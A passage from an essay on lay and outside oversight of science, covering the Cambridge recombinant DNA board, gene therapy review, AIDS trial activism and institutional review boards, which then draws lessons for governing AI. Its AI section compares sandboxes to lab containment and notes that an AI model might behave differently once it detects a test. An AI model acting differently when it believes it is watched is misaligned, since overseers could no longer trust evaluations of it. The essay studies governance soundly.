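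It therefore rejected "playing God" as a reason for a ban but accepted it as a reason for oversight. It found no fundamentally new ethical problem in treating a patient's own cells but was more cautious about changes that patients would pass on to their children. It also called for people other than scientists to help review proposals. The NIH's existing committee on recombinant DNA formed a group that included ethicists and lawyers, which wrote a list of questions for researchers to answer before they tried gene therapy on anyone. The first approved trial began in 1990.

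Review didn't prevent every disaster. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial that an NIH committee had reviewed. The NIH ended these reviews of individual trials in 2019, partly because other bodies were by then doing the same work.

This looks like a good example of the translation into secular terms that Habermas later recommended. But in *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans argues that something was lost when commissions replaced the theologians' questions about what genetic engineering was for with narrower ones about safety and consent. He has a point, because a review committee can check a consent form much more easily than it can decide what kind of people there should be. Still, the clergy did get the process they had asked for.

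### Patients redesign drug trials

In the mid-1980s most people with AIDS died within a few years of their diagnosis. AZT was the first drug that clearly helped. In a trial of 282 patients, researchers gave about half of them AZT and the rest a placebo. When they stopped the trial in 1986, 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. The result was convincing, but a method that depended on counting deaths appalled many patients.

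The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how AIDS drug trials often barred participants from taking other medicines, even ones that prevented deadly infections, and excluded many people who wanted to join. Patients responded by breaking the rules. Some had chemists analyse their capsules to find out whether they were on the placebo, and some shared their pills with other participants. The strict rules were meant to produce clean data, but they led patients to act in ways that made the data less reliable.

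Activists in groups such as ACT UP in New York and Project Inform in San Francisco set out to change the rules. Most had no scientific training. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter, began by compiling a glossary of terms he didn't understand. Iris Long, a chemist who had worked in the drug industry, taught other members of ACT UP how trials worked. They read trial protocols, went to conferences and argued with researchers, until the best of them had something close to interactional expertise.

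AIDS activists proposed that trials admit a wider range of patients, including more women and drug users, and let participants take other medicines they needed. They also proposed a "parallel track", through which people who couldn't join a trial could get the experimental drug. Some statisticians already thought that trials should more closely resemble ordinary medical practice, so the activists had allies within the field. By 1990 activists had seats on the committees of the federal AIDS trial network. They had no legal power, but they could embarrass officials with protests, and researchers couldn't run trials without volunteers.

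The activists' success in getting the FDA to approve drugs sooner had a serious drawback. The approvals relied on *surrogate markers*, measurements that should predict whether patients will live longer, and usually on the number of a certain type of immune cell in the blood. In 1993 Concorde, a European trial with 1,749 participants, reported that giving AZT to people before they had symptoms raised their cell counts but didn't help them live longer over three years. In 1994 Harrington's new organisation, the Treatment Action Group, infuriated other activists by asking the FDA to require a large trial before it approved the first of a new class of drugs.

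The new drugs worked very well in combination with older ones. The FDA approved several of them quickly, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Many people would have died during a long delay. But the FDA now uses accelerated approval for many other diseases, and companies don't always finish the studies they promise. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that follow-up trials were incomplete for 104 of 278 accelerated approvals, and behind schedule for 35 of those 104.

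Epstein also writes that the leading activists were mostly white, educated gay men, whose priorities differed from those of people with AIDS who were poor, female or addicted to drugs. As the leaders learned more science, they sounded more like researchers, and some fellow activists stopped trusting them. Karpf has a similar worry about embedded evaluators, though Harrington was not paid to agree.

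### Medical rules for historians

In 1972 a reporter revealed that US government doctors had watched about 400 black men in Alabama go without treatment for syphilis for decades. Congress responded in 1974 with a law requiring institutions that wanted federal money for research on human subjects to have the research approved by an *institutional review board*, a committee that weighs a study's risks and checks that participants consent.

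The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that these rules were written with medicine and behavioural experiments in mind, but broadly enough to cover interviews. The national commission that advised on them included doctors, lawyers, ethicists and two specialists in the biology of behaviour, but no sociologist, anthropologist or historian. Many of its members were distinguished experts, but few knew the fields whose methods they were judging, so this was closer to epistemic trespassing than to ignorant laypeople meddling in science.

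The rules fitted fields such as anthropology and oral history badly. A doctor running a drug trial can describe the whole procedure in advance, but an anthropologist who lives in a village for a year can't list the questions she will ask. The signed consent form that protects a patient may endanger someone who criticises a dictator, because it puts his name on paper. Some boards told oral historians to make their interviewees anonymous or to destroy the tapes, which defeats the purpose of oral history.

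Social scientists protested, and in 1981 the government exempted most surveys and interviews. But in the late 1990s federal officials suspended research at several universities because of oversight failures, mostly in medicine, and nervous administrators elsewhere made their boards review nearly everything. A revised federal rule that plainly excluded oral history, journalism and biography did not take effect until 2019.

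Defenders of the boards point out that social research can also do harm. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men have sex in public toilets, traced them through their number plates, and interviewed them at home in disguise a year later. If exposed, the men could have lost their jobs or marriages. Researchers, like AI developers, have an interest in going ahead. Barke (2005) explains in *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research* that the boards combine experts with lay members and apply a version of the precautionary principle to uncertain risks. The boards can also waive the signature on a consent form when it would put somebody in danger.

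These are good reasons for some kind of oversight, but they don't show that a system designed for medicine was the right kind. Schrag complains that the government never seriously investigated how often social research did harm or whether review would prevent it. A review committee at Stanford had approved the 1971 prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Boards also rarely notice what is lost when they block a harmless study, because nobody finds out what it would have discovered.

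### Comparing the four

| Case | Did the outsiders learn the field? | Ends or methods? | Power to bind? | Could the rules change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board | Yes, over several months | Mostly methods, which experts had suggested | Yes, through the council | Yes, fairly easily |
| Clergy's letter | Very little | Ends, and a process for discussing them | No | Yes, the NIH changed its reviews several times |
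| AIDS activists | Yes, over several years | Both, in detail | No, but trials needed volunteers | Yes, and some activists changed their own minds |
| Review boards | They knew medicine better than social science | Mostly methods | Yes, through federal funding | Yes, but very slowly |

The outsiders who prescribed methods did better when they had learned the field. For example, when the Cambridge council revised its rules in 1981, it required laboratories to be "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects, which worried Vellucci. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes Hayes objecting that this was impossible, because the experiments used animals and animals guarantee insects. Both were politicians without scientific training, but Hayes had spent 100 hours on the subject. The clergy knew less than either of them, but their ignorance did little damage because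 they asked for so little.

Legal power alone doesn't explain much about how outside rules turned out. The Cambridge board and the federal rules both had legal power behind them, with very different results, and the AIDS activists, who had none, changed more than the board did. But legal power makes mistakes more harmful. If the national commission had only advised historians to use consent forms, they could have ignored it.

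A rule can survive a mistake if it can be updated. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) requires laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines and any later amendments, so when the NIH learns something and amends its guidelines, the city's rule changes too. This also gives part of the decision back to the NIH, which some of the critics had never trusted. Companies also dislike rules that change too easily. When Biogen wanted to build in Cambridge in 1980, it accepted inspections and fees but resisted an annual review of its permit, which could have closed a site worth millions. The city settled for an annual inspection. Scheffler reports that the negotiations also revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules in 1978.

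### How AI differs

AI develops much faster than recombinant DNA research did. Cambridge held up the research for seven months, while Amodei considers even six weeks very substantial in the race between AI companies. By the time a board like Cambridge's had finished studying a model, the developer would probably have replaced it. The board could instead study a practice, such as how companies check their sandboxes, which changes more slowly than the models. But evidence about AI also goes out of date in a more dangerous way. Biologists worried less about recombinant DNA as they learned more, so the NIH could relax its guidelines. A developer may learn that this year's model is safe and then build a more capable one, to which that evidence may not apply.

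AI companies are also more secretive. The Cambridge board could ask for the plans for Harvard's laboratory, even though Harvard announced the public meeting about it in the classified advertisements, as a renovation, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Wald and his wife, the biologist Ruth Hubbard, could oppose their own university's project in public and remain professors there. An engineer who publicly opposed her AI company's project might lose her job. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* adds that AI is opaque for other reasons too, including its technical complexity and processes that nobody can explain. AIDS activists could learn most of what they needed from journals and conferences, but anyone checking whether a developer obeys demand C, which would keep graders away from a model's written reasoning, has to see the training logs.

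Private ownership makes AI harder to control, though it is less clear how much harder. The NIH could attach conditions to its grants, and universities followed the federal rules on human subjects because they wanted federal money. AI companies mostly pay for their own research. Biotechnology companies did too, and the NIH guidelines didn't bind them, but Cambridge could still regulate them because they needed building permits and sewers. Biogen put up with the rules because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Others avoided strict towns, as Genentech did when it chose South San Francisco over communities where it feared new rules. AI developers need land and electricity, but a town that turns away a data centre can't control what the company trains in another state.

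The dangers also differ in how easily safeguards against them can be tested. The NIH guidelines combined secure rooms with weakened bacteria, in case the rooms failed. In AI, a sandbox roughly corresponds to the secure room and alignment to the weakened bacteria, since alignment is meant to make an escape harmless. Biologists could measure how well the weakened strain survived outside the laboratory, and the NIH wanted fewer than one cell in 100 million to pass on the new DNA. Developers have no comparable measurement for alignment, and an AI model, unlike a bacterium, might behave differently because it has detected the test.

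### How much can four cases prove?

People remember these cases partly because they make good stories, so they may not be typical. Leber shows how Cambridge came to be remembered. The historian Charles Weiner and his colleagues at MIT recorded interviews with 122 people involved in the recombinant DNA debate and filmed the Cambridge hearings. Later historians relied heavily on that collection, so they wrote much more about Cambridge than about the other towns that passed rules. One of the main historians, Sheldon Krimsky, had also sat on the Cambridge board, and reviewers accused him of bias. Schrag has a stake in his subject too, because he is a historian who interviews people and has long criticized the review boards.

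Other cases would support different conclusions. Issues in Science and Technology picked nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the lie detector, and concluded that self-policing by experts is never enough. Someone who distrusts outsiders could pick a case where outside power did far more harm than requiring an unnecessary consent form. In the Soviet Union, Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and in 1948 the authorities suppressed genetics.

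Even four cases drawn at random would prove little. If we counted three as successes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of four yes-or-no factors, which can combine in 16 ways. The review boards knew little about the field, prescribed detailed methods, had legal power and revised their rules slowly, so nobody can tell from this case which of these did the most damage.

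A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. The Cambridge case shows that laypeople can learn enough to set a reasonable technical rule, and the case of the oral historians' tapes shows that experts from a neighbouring field don't always do it well. But we can't tell from these cases how often a citizens' board on AI would do as well as the one in Cambridge, especially if the companies refused to show it their plans.
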